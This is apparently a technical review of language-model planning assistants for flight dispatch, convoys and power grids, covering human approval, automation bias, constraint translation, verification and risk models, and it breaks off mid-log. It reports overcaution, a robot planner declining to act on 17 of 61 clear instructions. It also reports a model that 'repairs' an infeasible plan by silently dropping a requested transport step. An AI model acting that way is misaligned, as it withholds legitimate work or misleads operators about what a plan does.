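# Language-model assistants for operators who plan in high-stakes settings, and the case for human approval

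## What the operator, the risk model and the language model each do

A planning assistant is a program that helps a trained person, the operator, choose a course of action. The operator is responsible for the plan and its consequences. The newest kind of assistant uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary words. Developers now offer such assistants to people who route aircraft, run power grids, drive planetary rovers and plan emergency or military operations. The assistant consists of the language model and its prompts, tools and documents. It usually works with two older kinds of software. A solver searches for the best plan under stated goals and constraints, and a risk model gives the probability and size of bad outcomes for a plan.

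Most of the argument about these assistants is over whether a person should have to approve each plan before it takes effect, an arrangement engineers call human in the loop. Supporters say approval guards against plans that are plausible but wrong. Critics say people approve plans too readily or too slowly for the safeguard to be worthwhile. Both claims depend on who does which part of the work. Flight planning is a useful example because researchers were studying that division of labour decades before language models existed.

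### A shift at the dispatch desk

An airline dispatcher plans flights before departure and amends the plans during flight. In the United States, the dispatcher shares responsibility for each flight with its captain. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the task as getting an aircraft to its destination on time, safely, in reasonable comfort and without using much fuel. Crews rarely follow the first plan exactly, because storms move off their forecast tracks, traffic keeps an aircraft below its best altitude, a runway closes or a passenger falls ill. Each time, somebody must decide whether to change the altitude, speed, route or destination.

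One of the test problems in that study, based on real weather data, illustrates the difficulty. A summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio has been in the air for two minutes. Thunderstorms with tops as high as 43,000 feet lie across its path, and the aircraft cannot climb above 33,000 feet. It can fly around them to the east or west. The forecast shows no turbulence or rain on the eastern route, but that route passes between two severe storm cells that could merge. The western route is the better choice, even though it has some rough air.

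The dispatcher has to work this out while the aircraft covers seven or eight miles a minute, and each waypoint it passes removes an option. In another test problem, two pilots left the original route at the second possible turning point instead of the first, which used more fuel. Most errors have modest consequences like this. Pilots who chose the wrong side of one storm used about 3% more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later, and a pilot who went east around the whole Texas system used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed. Flying an airliner into a thunderstorm is a rare but far more serious error.

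Some of the dispatcher's limits are hard constraints, which a plan must meet, such as having enough fuel and a long enough runway to land on. Others are soft constraints, which a plan should meet but may break with a penalty. At the time of the study, 33,000 feet was an eastbound altitude over the continental United States, but controllers could let a westbound flight use it if no eastbound traffic was near. The goals also compete. In a problem with an isolated storm near Dallas, some pilots went north to save about 2% in fuel, and others went south to stay well clear of the storm. Smith and colleagues concluded that there was no objective way to tell which pilots were right.

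### Solvers and risk models before language models

Software took over much of the calculation of airline routes long ago. According to HindSight (2019), a magazine on air traffic safety, airlines first moved the choice of route from pilots to planning staff. They then gave those staff programs that combine cost and weather data and calculate even the cruising level in advance.

Smith and colleagues built an experimental program of this type and tested it with thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of flying experience. In the first and simplest version, the pilot drew a route from waypoint to waypoint, and the computer filled in the altitudes and speeds that used the least fuel. The second version added a route solver. The pilot entered the destination and the maximum acceptable turbulence and precipitation, and the solver returned the shortest route within those limits or a notice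 that none existed. The third version also automatically displayed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

Adjusting such a solver was hard because it had only those three settings. A pilot who wanted to arrive before a certain hour, or to keep a wider margin from one particular storm, could not enter that preference and had to draw the route by hand. Questioning the solver was even harder because it treated the forecast as certain. It gave the arrival time, distance and remaining fuel for its eastern route around the Texas storms, but not the chance that the gap would close. Pilots could open the weather maps with one click, but they had to doubt the forecast before they would check the maps for that risk. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, a journal article on the same work, attributes the problem to the incomplete models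 of the world in such tools, which make them "brittle" in situations their designers did not foresee.

A risk model estimates how likely a plan is to go wrong. It replaces the single forecast with many possible ones and counts how often the plan fails. The method also suits the planning of Mars rover drives. If the gap closes in eight of a hundred simulated afternoons, the eastern route has an 8% chance of trouble. This estimate is useful, but it depends on assumptions about how storms grow, and an operator who doubts them usually needs a specialist to change them.

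None of this made the tools unpopular. One pilot in the experiment wished for something like it in daily operations. In three of the four test problems, every plan the pilots chose was acceptable. Working dispatchers have also been willing to reject a tool's suggestions. When Alaska Airlines tried a route optimiser called Flyways for six months from mid-2020, its dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The airline then bought a multiyear licence. We can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the dispatchers were right to reject the suggestions they did.

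### Translator, proposer, explainer

A language model can play three roles in this work. As a translator, it turns the operator's words into the formal goals and constraints that a solver accepts. As a proposer, it suggests the plan itself. As an explainer, it puts the output of the solver and the risk model into sentences. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of language models in autonomous systems, divides the work into eight roles. Its "formulator" corresponds to the translator, and its "candidate proposer" and "planner" correspond to the proposer. The review's main point is that, for every role, the role determines what to measure. For a formulator, the measure is how well the specification expresses the intended requirement, and for a planner, it is how often the plans are valid.

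A translator's typical failure is a silent error, which produces a plausible plan and no warning. Suppose that, in the Texas problem, a dispatcher types "find a smooth way round the storms". If the translator sets turbulence and precipitation to "none", Smith and colleagues' solver returns the poor eastern route. If it sets both to "light", the solver returns the good western one. Both routes are correct for the settings entered, so checking the solver's arithmetic would not catch the translator's mistake. The old three-setting form required the pilot to choose the setting.

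A proposer can fail more visibly by suggesting a plan that breaks a rule, which software can catch if somebody has written the rule down. Samani and Atkeson describe an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model released in 2023, planned how to rearrange toy blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After a conventional checking program returned the faulty plans for revision, 88 were valid. When GPT-4 judged plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. These results come from an old model and are weak evidence about current ones, but a checker that does not share the planner's weaknesses is an advantage whatever the model's age. Early this year, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed reasoning about physical space among the simple-looking tasks that leading systems did poorly, though newer models may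 have overcome this. A rule checker will also pass a plan that is valid but poor, as the eastern route was.

The explainer can mislead the operator by misstating a number or giving a reason that played no part in the solver's choice. Faithfulness, the share of an assistant's factual statements that its tools or documents support, measures these errors but not omissions. For example, "The eastern route avoids all forecast turbulence and precipitation" is faithful, but a dispatcher who read only that sentence would not know about the two storm cells on either side.

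One assistant often does all three jobs in a single conversation, and an error in one job can then make an error in another harder to notice. For example, if the assistant misreads "smooth", it will explain the plan using the same misreading, so the explanation will fit the plan.

One robotics study favours having the language model contribute knowledge and conventional software do the risk calculation. Samani and Atkeson describe a household robot, COCO-TAMP, that used a language model's knowledge of where people keep things. When a conventional statistical method combined that knowledge with the robot's observations, average planning and execution time in simulation was 62.7% lower than without that knowledge. When the language model updated the probabilities directly, the robot failed in three of five trials, though five trials are very few.

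### Levels of automation

How much the operator still decides is separate from what the language model does. The usual measure of the operator's role in decisions is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in the 1970s and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
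| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

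The 2000 paper added that a system can have a different level of automation at each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Flyways, for example, gathers weather and traffic data with little human help but only suggests which action to choose.

The scale gives three ways of organising oversight, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. Where a person must approve each plan, as at level 5, the aircraft stays on its old route, which may lead into the storm. Where a person supervises with a power to stop, as at level 6, the new plan takes effect. Where a person audits afterwards, as at levels 7 and 8, the plan has already taken effect, and the review can only improve later ones. Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999), in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National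 Airspace System*, make the same distinction between approving and stepping in, which they call control by permission and management by exception. The term "human in the loop" covers only arrangements in which the plan waits for the person.

The scale is more useful for describing automation than for predicting what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and experiments give some reason for that doubt. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked on a simulated control task. Automating the execution of decisions helped them most during normal operation but hurt their recovery when the automation failed. Performance was worse when person and machine generated options together than when either did so alone,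 which raises doubts about assistants promoted for joint planning. In its design standard *Automation* (2003), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls for users to have an active role at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system by watching it passively.

### Automation bias

Approval protects against a bad plan only if the person approving it would notice that it is bad. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, or to miss what it leaves out. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice despite other available information that contradicts it, or without consulting that information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not report it.

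The flight over Texas produced a clear case of an error of commission. Smith and colleagues had chosen the problem because the solver's automatic suggestion, the eastern route, was poor. One of the ten pilots who could only draw their own routes chose a poor plan, as did three of the ten who could request a route from the solver and four of the ten who saw its suggestion without requesting it. The groups are too small for the difference between three and four to mean anything. The difference between one and four is more suggestive of an effect, and the pilots' spoken reasoning during the task supports one. Several of those who received the suggestion examined a western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then went back to the solver's route without considering whether the storms beside it might spread. One of them said afterwards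 that he would prefer the western route.

Skitka's own experiment gives a cleaner comparison for omission errors. Eighty students did a simplified flying task, tracking a target, watching gauges and responding to waypoints. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. All the students knew that the gauges were always right, and those with the aid knew that it could fail. The aid failed to announce six of a hundred events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Yet the aid raised correct responses from about 84 to about 89 in a hundred, so an aid can improve average performance and still make its users do worse when it fails.

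The experiment tested students on a simple task, so it leaves open how large the effect is among professionals such as dispatchers. Expertise does not seem to prevent it, however. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found a related problem, complacency, in both novices and experts. People paid less attention to automated tasks when other work competed for their attention, and simple practice did not remove the problem.

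Researchers disagree about what causes these errors. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the bias as a tendency to rely too much on AI systems. Smith and colleagues thought labels such as "overreliant" were shallow, because the pilots they studied had clearly considered alternatives. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that such labels can also lead to the wrong remedy, because they suggest retraining the operator when the cause may lie elsewhere. A second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, partly supports their warning. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. Adding a second crew member, or printing the word "Verify" beside each directive, reduced neither kind.

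## Turning the operator's request into goals and constraints

The assistant translates the request before it does anything else, so a mistake in translation, such as misreading "smooth" in the Texas problem, carries through to the later steps. The risk model will then correctly calculate the risk of a plan that doesn't match what the operator meant.

### A convoy with three hours of daylight

In an invented example, an officer has to send a supply convoy to a depot with three hours of daylight left and types, "Get them there before dark and keep the risk low." The risk model has already assessed the three possible routes.

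| Route | Driving time | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 hours | 6% |
| B | 2.6 hours | 1.5% |
| C | 3.4 hours | 0.4% |

The solver needs a number for "low", and the officer has not given one. If the officer means at most 2%, the answer is B, because A is too risky and C arrives after dark. If the translator writes 10% instead and asks for the shortest time, the solver returns A, which saves 36 minutes but carries four times B's risk. If the translator writes 0.5%, the solver finds no plan, because only C is safe enough and it arrives after dark.

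Only the 0.5% misreading produces a warning. Route A arrives with an hour to spare and meets every limit in the formal problem, so nothing about it looks wrong. An organisation that judged its translator by operators' complaints would hear about the overcautious misreadings but miss most of the lenient ones, the ones that put convoys at risk.

Any limit below 1.5% gives no plan, any limit from 1.5% up to just under 6% gives plan B, and any limit of 6% or more gives plan A. The translator therefore has to establish whether a 6% chance of failure is acceptable, not the officer's exact limit.

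### From a sentence to a formal problem

The translator first extracts the destination, the deadline and the operator's wish about risk from the request. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, split the translation into two passes. A language model first lists every quantity in the text with its role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. It then writes the formal model, in which it may refer to quantities only by their labels on that list. Anyone checking the result can trace each number in the formal model back to a phrase in the request.

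Next the translator sorts hard constraints from soft ones. "Before dark" sounds hard. "Keep the risk low" could be a hard limit or a preference to weigh against time. B takes 36 minutes longer than A and removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, which is eight minutes per point. If low risk is a preference, the officer should get B if they would give up more than eight minutes to remove a point of risk, and A if they would give up less. Some systems skip this sorting. *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration at MIT that treats every constraint a user types as hard. This keeps the solver from exploring poor plans, but it can also leave the user with no plan.

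The assistant then needs specific values for vague terms such as "low" and "dark". "Dark", for example, could mean sunset or the end of twilight. These values can come from standing orders, the operator or the language model's own guess. Guessing is the most convenient option but also the worst, because nobody will know a value was guessed unless the assistant marks it.

With the values filled in, the translator writes the problem in a form that suits the solver. As an optimisation model, the convoy problem takes two lines:

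```
minimise    time(r)    for r in {A, B, C}
subject to  time(r) <= 3.0,   risk(r) <= 0.02
```

A planning language suits problems where the plan is a sequence of actions. In PDDL3, the one that Favier and colleagues use, the deadline and a ban on using a certain ford would read:

```
(:constraints (and (within 3.0 (at convoy depot))
                   (always (not (at convoy ford)))))
```

Temporal logic expresses the same thing more briefly. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, here F for "at some moment" and G for "at every moment":

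```
F[0,3] depot  &  G[0,3] !ford
```

Neither of the last two versions mentions risk. A limit on the probability of failure is a chance constraint, which requires a risk model.

Any of these formats can also limit what an operator can ask for. Favier and colleagues note that their system cannot correctly encode some constraints because the problem description lacks the facts those constraints refer to. For example, if a planning model doesn't represent visibility, "stay out of sight of the ridge" cannot be encoded correctly.

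### How often language models get it right

*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test of how well language models write optimisation programs. The team generated each problem as data, solved it with conventional software and then had a language model describe it in words, so the optimal value was known in advance. The tested models had to write a program that reached that value.

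| Model | Resource allocation, numbers in prose | Average of eleven other kinds of problem | Of those, transport under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 87.6% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.9% | 86.7% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 87.9% | 86.2% | 70% |

The problems in the last column are the most similar to the convoy problem because they include chance constraints. Gao and colleagues attribute many of the failures on these problems to errors in the structure of the model, such as a chance constraint in the wrong form. With only 50 problems of each kind, the gap between 62% and 70% could easily be noise.

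In the resource allocation problems, between 60% and 92% of the failures by capable models had the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong result. The models had set up the problem correctly but miscopied its numbers. More data made these errors more common. On three kinds of problem, GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 68% when the tables grew from under 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to around 30,000, although the structure stayed the same. The score of the smaller GPT-5-Nano fell from 72% to 11%.

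In the convoy problem, a translator that miscopied A's risk as 0.6% would send the convoy down A even with the correct 2% limit. To prevent this, the language model can write code that reads the numbers from a file instead of copying them itself. When Gao and colleagues tested this approach, accuracy rose by 12 to 27 percentage points on the kinds of problem where copying was the main difficulty. That gain assumes that the file is correct. An operator's risk figures are usually in a database already, which makes a correct file easier to produce than if the numbers were buried in an email.

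All three models in the table have successors, which probably score higher. The tests also leave out a hard part of the job. Their descriptions supply the data the problem needs, so the model doesn't have to work out what an operator means by a word like "low".

Scores on older benchmarks are much lower when the problems are more realistic. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists best results of 97.3% on NL4Opt, a set of short textbook problems; 57% on IndustryOR, which draws on real industrial cases; and 31.1% on RetailOpt-190, where many constraints interact.

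The evidence for temporal logic is thinner and less encouraging. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) tested how well DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, translated written instructions into temporal-logic formulas for a vehicle that moves among coloured regions. In a pilot with 40 instructions and ten translations of each, 98.5% of the formulas were well formed, but only 46% meant the same as the reference formula. Some of the others were harmless because they were stricter than the instruction, so a vehicle that satisfied them would still follow it. The main experiment therefore counted a translation as safe if it was equivalent to the reference formula or stricter. By that standard, the most frequent of ten translations was safe for 72.6% of the instructions, and for 81.0% on a more general benchmark.

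### Errors in the answer keys

Many published scores rest on unreliable answer keys. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) puts the error rate at no less than 26.4% for NL4Opt and 54.0% for IndustryOR. *OptiMind* (2025), a project to train small models for this work, found that 50% of IndustryOR, 51% of Mamo-Complex and 41% of OptMATH problems needed correction or clarification. Those figures include problems with ambiguous wording or missing data as well as wrong answers. Li and Hai found a lower rate for NL4Opt with a narrower test. They compared the benchmark's annotated models with its published answers, and 18 of 207 disagreed. This method misses mistakes that appear in both the annotation and the answer.

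These error rates make the top scores hard to interpret. If a quarter of NL4Opt's answers are wrong, a model that translated every problem correctly could not score 97.3% against them. Either the score was measured against a corrected answer key, or the model learned to reproduce the key's mistakes. The 31.1% on RetailOpt-190 is more reliable because people checked the benchmark's solutions by hand. Gao and colleagues' results are also more reliable because the solver produced the answers before anyone wrote the questions.

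Comparing only the final value also misses some errors, because a wrong model can reach the right value. Li and Hai planted single errors in correct models and found that 23.8% of 5,545 faulty versions still gave the correct optimum. Among models with a constraint missing, the share was 42%. The same can happen in the convoy problem. If the model omits the daylight limit but keeps the 2% risk limit, the solver still returns B, because B is faster than C. The error changes the result only when B is closed. The solver then finds no plan with the correct model, but with the faulty one it picks C, and the convoy arrives 24 minutes after dark.

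### What software can check by itself

The simplest check, whether the model runs and has a solution, catches very few errors. Li and Hai cite work by Lian and colleagues in which the share of models that produced a solution exceeded the share that were correct by up to 90 percentage points.

A better check is to change a number and see whether the answer changes in the right direction. For example, giving the convoy four hours of daylight instead of three cannot make the best plan worse, so a model in which it does must be faulty. Li and Hai built a set of such tests from the mathematics of optimisation, and the tests wrongly flagged none of 326 correct models. An earlier method, which flags a model when a large change in one number barely changes the result, wrongly flagged 54.9% of them.

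The tests raise no false alarms, but in exchange they miss many errors. They caught 44.5% of planted errors when they had a trusted description of the problem to compare against, and 29.2% when they had only the information available in real use. In real-use conditions, they caught none of the 846 missing constraints, because a constraint that the translator left out is also absent from the list of things to test. The method also can't catch the 10% misreading, because a 10% limit on risk behaves as a limit should and nothing in the officer's sentence specifies its size.

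Another approach compares the written mathematics with the program that the solver runs, since a language model usually produces both. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a logic solver that either proves the two equivalent or finds a specific difference, such as a plan that one allows and the other forbids. It identified 1,905 mismatched pairs among 18,204 outputs from Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024. A check that changed numbers and observed the result flagged 9.5% of those mismatches. A language model used as a judge flagged 86.9% of them, but also 58.2% of the pairs that matched.

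The two versions can agree and still be wrong. After automatic repair, 88.2% of outputs had mathematics and code that matched, but only 40.2% both matched and gave the reference answer. Some of that gap may come from faulty answer keys, but much of it probably comes from requirements that both versions got wrong. Zhang and colleagues can also test a model against the original request, but this requires translating the request into formal requirements, which was the original difficulty.

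A second language model can read the request itself, so it may notice what is missing. The best judge in Li and Hai's comparison, DeepSeek-V4-flash with five votes per case, flagged 93.2% of 132 faulty models and 11.7% of 60 correct ones. In a larger trial, with a single vote on models that a language model had written, it flagged 35.6% of those with the right answer. Li and Hai suggest acting first on the mathematical tests, whose alarms are proofs, and treating the judge's verdicts as advice, which seems sensible. However, the judge may interpret "low" the same way the translator did, and then it won't flag an error in that interpretation.

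### Reading the problem back

Only the operator knows what the request meant, so the assistant has to show its interpretation at some point. Favier and colleagues' system does this twice. It first splits the request into explicit constraints in plain words, with a short explanation, and the operator can correct them. After the system encodes the constraints and checks their syntax, a different language model translates the code back into ordinary language. The second stage is more valuable because it describes the code itself. A summary written from the request would sound right even if the code were wrong, and a model that had made the original mistake might repeat it when describing the code. Favier and colleagues do not report how many mistakes either stage catches.

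Whether a restatement helps depends on its wording. "Fastest low-risk route before dark" fits the correct problem and the 10% misreading equally well. A more useful version would be: "Arrive within 3.0 hours. Chance of failure at most 10% (assumed, no figure given). Among the routes that qualify, take the fastest." The officer can object to a stated number more easily than to a missing constraint, so reading back is weak against omissions unless the assistant sets the original request beside the list and marks any phrase that produced no constraint. Reading back also depends on the operator noticing a misreading, and experiments with people would have to test whether operators do.

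### Asking before planning

An assistant can also ask the operator to clarify. Few studies measure how well this works, and the clearest uses a simulated household robot. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026), a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, mention of things that are not on the map, and contradiction with the map. The system then followed fixed rules to carry out the instruction, ask a question or refuse. An ambiguity score above 0.4 led to a question, unless one of the other scores was high enough for a refusal.

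The system asked about 36 of 41 ambiguous instructions, such as "Go to the chair" in a flat with several chairs. A plain language-model planner asked about 32, and a planner with tools for searching the map asked about 24. But the system also did not act on 17 of 61 clear instructions, and it produced the right plan for only 43% of the 61, against 80% for the plain planner. Across all instructions, the plain planner chose correctly whether to act, ask or refuse 85.0% of the time, against 84.0% for the system. Sobczak and colleagues argue that a wrong plan can do more harm than a refusal. That is a fair argument for a convoy, though a delay can also do harm when daylight is running out.

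The number of questions matters less if each one is worth asking. In the convoy problem, the assistant could first solve for several readings of "low" and ask only if the plans differ. Most people would find it hard to answer "What is your maximum acceptable failure probability?" They could more easily answer "Would you accept a 6% chance of failure instead of 1.5% to arrive 36 minutes earlier?", and their answer would settle the choice between A and B. This works only when the assistant recognises that a word is open to interpretation, which it can't look up in a database the way it can check a map for several chairs.

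### When no plan exists

A request with no feasible plan at least produces a warning, which the assistant must then explain. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the request in temporal logic and then split the formula into parts. For each part, their software calculates the starting positions from which the vehicle could satisfy it. If the actual starting position isn't among them, the part is infeasible, and the language model explains the problem to the operator. In one test, the researchers inserted a demand to be in two distant areas at once. The software identified that part as infeasible, and the assistant suggested visiting the areas separately.

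Checking feasibility with software is more reliable than asking a language model whether the plan is possible. In another test, a school bus had to make its stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but one stop lay beyond a zone that was closed until 9:00. ChatGPT-4o called the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 called it potentially feasible. The software correctly rejected all three translations. Those models are old, and current ones might well spot the closure, but the calculation doesn't depend on which model wrote the formula.

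The method has two limitations. First, it checks whether a formula can be satisfied, not whether it matches what the operator meant. In one published example, the instruction was not to enter a certain area before reaching a goal. ChatGPT-4o's formula put an extra "always" around that condition, so, read strictly, it bars the vehicle from the area whenever it is not at the goal, even if it has already reached the goal once. The mission was still possible under this formula, so the formula passed the check.

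The second is that conditions can be feasible one by one but impossible together, a limitation that Choi and colleagues acknowledge. The convoy with a 0.5% risk limit is an example. Routes A and B meet the deadline and route C meets the risk limit, so both conditions would pass if checked separately, even though no route meets both.

Some solvers can identify which constraints conflict. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a factory planning system whose solver returns the conflicting constraints. A language model then explains the conflict and proposes a repair, which is applied only if the user approves. In three of four infeasible cases, this worked in all five runs. In the fourth, the user had requested transport to a station that the conveyor could not reach. In two of the five runs,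 the model proposed changing the destination to station 3, where the part already was, instead of station 7, at the far end of the conveyor. This change made the constraints consistent, but the resulting plan omitted the transport step that the user had asked for.

That repair turned an obvious failure into a silent error. The same could happen with the convoy, because three different repairs make the problem solvable and each leads to a different plan. Raising the risk limit from 0.5% to 1.5% gives plan B, raising it to 6% gives plan A, and allowing 24 minutes of driving in the dark gives plan C. An operator who sees only "risk limit adjusted, plan found" approves one of these repairs without knowing what the choice was.

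### Sampling many translations and setting a bound

Bayat and Jungers' system, NL2RCtrl, attempts to give the operator a figure for how often misreadings get through, which none of the checks so far provides. It has the language model translate the same request ten times and discards formulas that are malformed or impossible to satisfy. It then groups the rest by meaning, ranks the groups by size, and joins the top few with "and", so that the plan must satisfy all of those readings. The system issues a controller (a program that steers the vehicle) if conventional software can build one for the combined formula, and otherwise abstains.

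Suppose seven of ten translations put the convoy's risk limit at 10% and three put it at 2%. If the system used only the most common reading, it would choose route A. If it combined both readings, it would choose route B, because the stricter limit decides. If there were also a 0.5% reading, no route would qualify and the system would abstain. But if all ten translations put the limit at 10%, the system would choose A even if that limit were wrong, because repeated sampling only protects against mistakes that vary between translations.

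The number of groups to combine comes from a calibration set of requests whose correct formulas are already known. The system tries each number k in turn and counts the errors, meaning the cases where it issues a controller although the combined formula does not guarantee the intended requirement. With n calibration cases and a chosen risk level α, it takes the smallest k for which

```
(errors with k groups + 1) / (n + 1) <= α
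```

If no k qualifies, it always abstains. The probability that it issues a controller that violates the operator's intended requirement is guaranteed to be at most α.

Bayat and Jungers calibrated the system on 300 requirements and tested it on 826 others. With α at 15%, it combined three groups, issued a controller for 84.6% of requests and made an error on 13.5%. Without this method, using a single translation produced controllers for 88.5% of requests and errors on 22.7%. With α at 10%, the system abstained every time because even combining all ten translations left too many errors. Presumably, the model often made the same mistake in every sample.

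The guarantee covers the chance that a request leads to a bad controller, with abstentions counted as successes. But an operator who has just received a controller wants to know how likely that controller is to be wrong. In the test that figure was 13.5 divided by 84.6, or about 16%, slightly above the 15% that the operator might think the system had promised. That error rate is also far too high for a real convoy.

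The bound also assumes exchangeability, which means that new requests must resemble the calibration set as if both had been drawn from the same pile in random order. An officer planning the first night convoy in an unfamiliar district is making a request unlike any in the calibration set, so the 15% figure no longer applies to it. The assumption also covers the model's translations, so a new version of the language model requires a new calibration, as does a change in who writes the requests or what they ask for. The calibration answers must also be correct, and the record of the optimisation benchmarks is a reason to check them. Only some of the entries in Bayat and Jungers' own data were manually reviewed.

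## Computing risk and choosing a plan

Once the assistant has translated the request into a formal problem, it needs figures for how likely each plan is to fail and how bad a failure would be. If the risk figures for the roads are wrong, the convoy can end up on the wrong road even if the assistant translated "keep the risk low" perfectly. Event trees and Monte Carlo simulation produce these figures, and chance constraints and conditional value at risk (CVaR) turn them into a rule for choosing between plans.

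### Event trees

An event tree starts with an accident and splits at each safety system, which either works or fails. Multiplying the accident's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of the outcome at its end. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simplified nuclear plant that has a large loss of coolant λ times a year on average. The emergency injection system works with probability P1 and the containment spray with probability P2, and the core melts unless both work.

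```
both work                       λ × P1 × P2          no meltdown
injection works, spray fails    λ × P1 × (1 − P2)    meltdown
injection fails                 λ × (1 − P1)         meltdown
```

Suppose the accident happens once in 10,000 years, injection works 99% of the time and the spray 98%. The core then melts about three times in a million years.

The branches cover every possibility, so their frequencies must add up to λ. In the tree that Xiao and colleagues printed, they don't, because the last branch, λ × (1 − P1) × (1 − P2), leaves out the cases where injection fails and the spray works. With the same numbers, that version gives two meltdowns in a million years instead of three, and neither figure looks odd on its own.

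Multiplying also assumes that the systems fail independently. This assumption is most dangerous where either of two pumps would be enough, because a single flood can disable both. If each pump fails once in a hundred demands, the formula gives one double failure in 10,000 demands, but the real rate could be many times higher.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Trees become unwieldy when the uncertain quantities vary continuously, as wind and electricity demand do. Monte Carlo simulation, the method behind the 8% figure for the Texas storms, runs the plan N times with values drawn at random and counts the failures:

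```
p = failures / N        standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / N )
```

For a power grid, each run removes a random combination of components and calculates whether the rest can still carry the load. *Agentic Application in Power Grid Static Analysis* (2026) describes grid reliability analysis as essentially this simulation combined with a power-flow calculation, which finds how much power each line carries.

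With only a hundred simulated afternoons, the 8% figure has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so the simulation's long-run figure could be from about 3% to 13%. Ten thousand runs would narrow that range to between 7.5% and 8.5%. But extra runs reduce only the sampling error, so if the simulated storms grow too slowly, the estimate will still be wrong after ten thousand runs.

### Chance constraints and CVaR

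A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad outcome and ignores how bad it is. CVaR averages the losses in the worst given share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Writing L for the loss, ε for the permitted probability and s for the share:

```
chance constraint:   P(L > limit) <= ε

CVaR:   (1/s) × Σ (probability × loss),
        starting from the worst outcome and stopping
        when the probabilities add up to s
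```

Suppose plan X has a 5% chance of a 10-hour delay and otherwise none, and plan Y always loses half an hour.

| Measure | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Chance of a delay over one hour | 5% | 0% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 hours | 0.5 hours |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |

A solver that minimises the mean ranks these plans equally. Both satisfy a chance constraint that allows a 5% chance of a delay over one hour, and X would still satisfy it if its delay were 100 hours instead of 10. Their CVaRs differ clearly, but CVaR depends on the share of worst outcomes somebody chose to average and on the estimated chance of a rare event. If the true chance of X's delay is 3%, its CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes falls from 10 hours to 6.

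A lower CVaR also doesn't always make Y the better plan. If the cargo is a donor organ with twenty minutes to spare, Y always ruins it, while X has a 95% chance of delivering it in time. Hours of delay would be the wrong measure of loss in that case, and no formula for the tail would correct that.

### Letting a solver do the calculation

How far an operator can rely on such figures depends partly on how much of the work the language model does. In GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, the model does none of the arithmetic. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes language-model agents that call conventional power-system software and are instructed never to invent its output.

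One of the agents handles contingency analysis, which tests whether the grid survives the loss of any single line or transformer. Jin and colleagues published the log of one such query on a standard test network with 118 buses, the junctions where lines meet. The steps were roughly these:

1. `solve_base_case` loads the network and calculates the cheapest way to run it with everything working. The solver finds a solution that breaks no voltage or line limit, but reported generation is 374 megawatts below the load of 4,242.
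2. `run_n1_contingency_analysis` removes each of the 173 lines and 13 transformers in turn and recalculates the flows. None of the 186 outages overloads a line. Across all of them, the software counts 665 cases of a bus outside its voltage limits.
3. The language model reads these results and names the five most critical elements: lines 6, 7, 171 and 49, and transformer 0.
4. `analyze_specific_contingency` examines some of those outages in more detail. Without line 171, the voltage at bus 117 falls to 0.929 of its nominal value, below the limit of 0.95.
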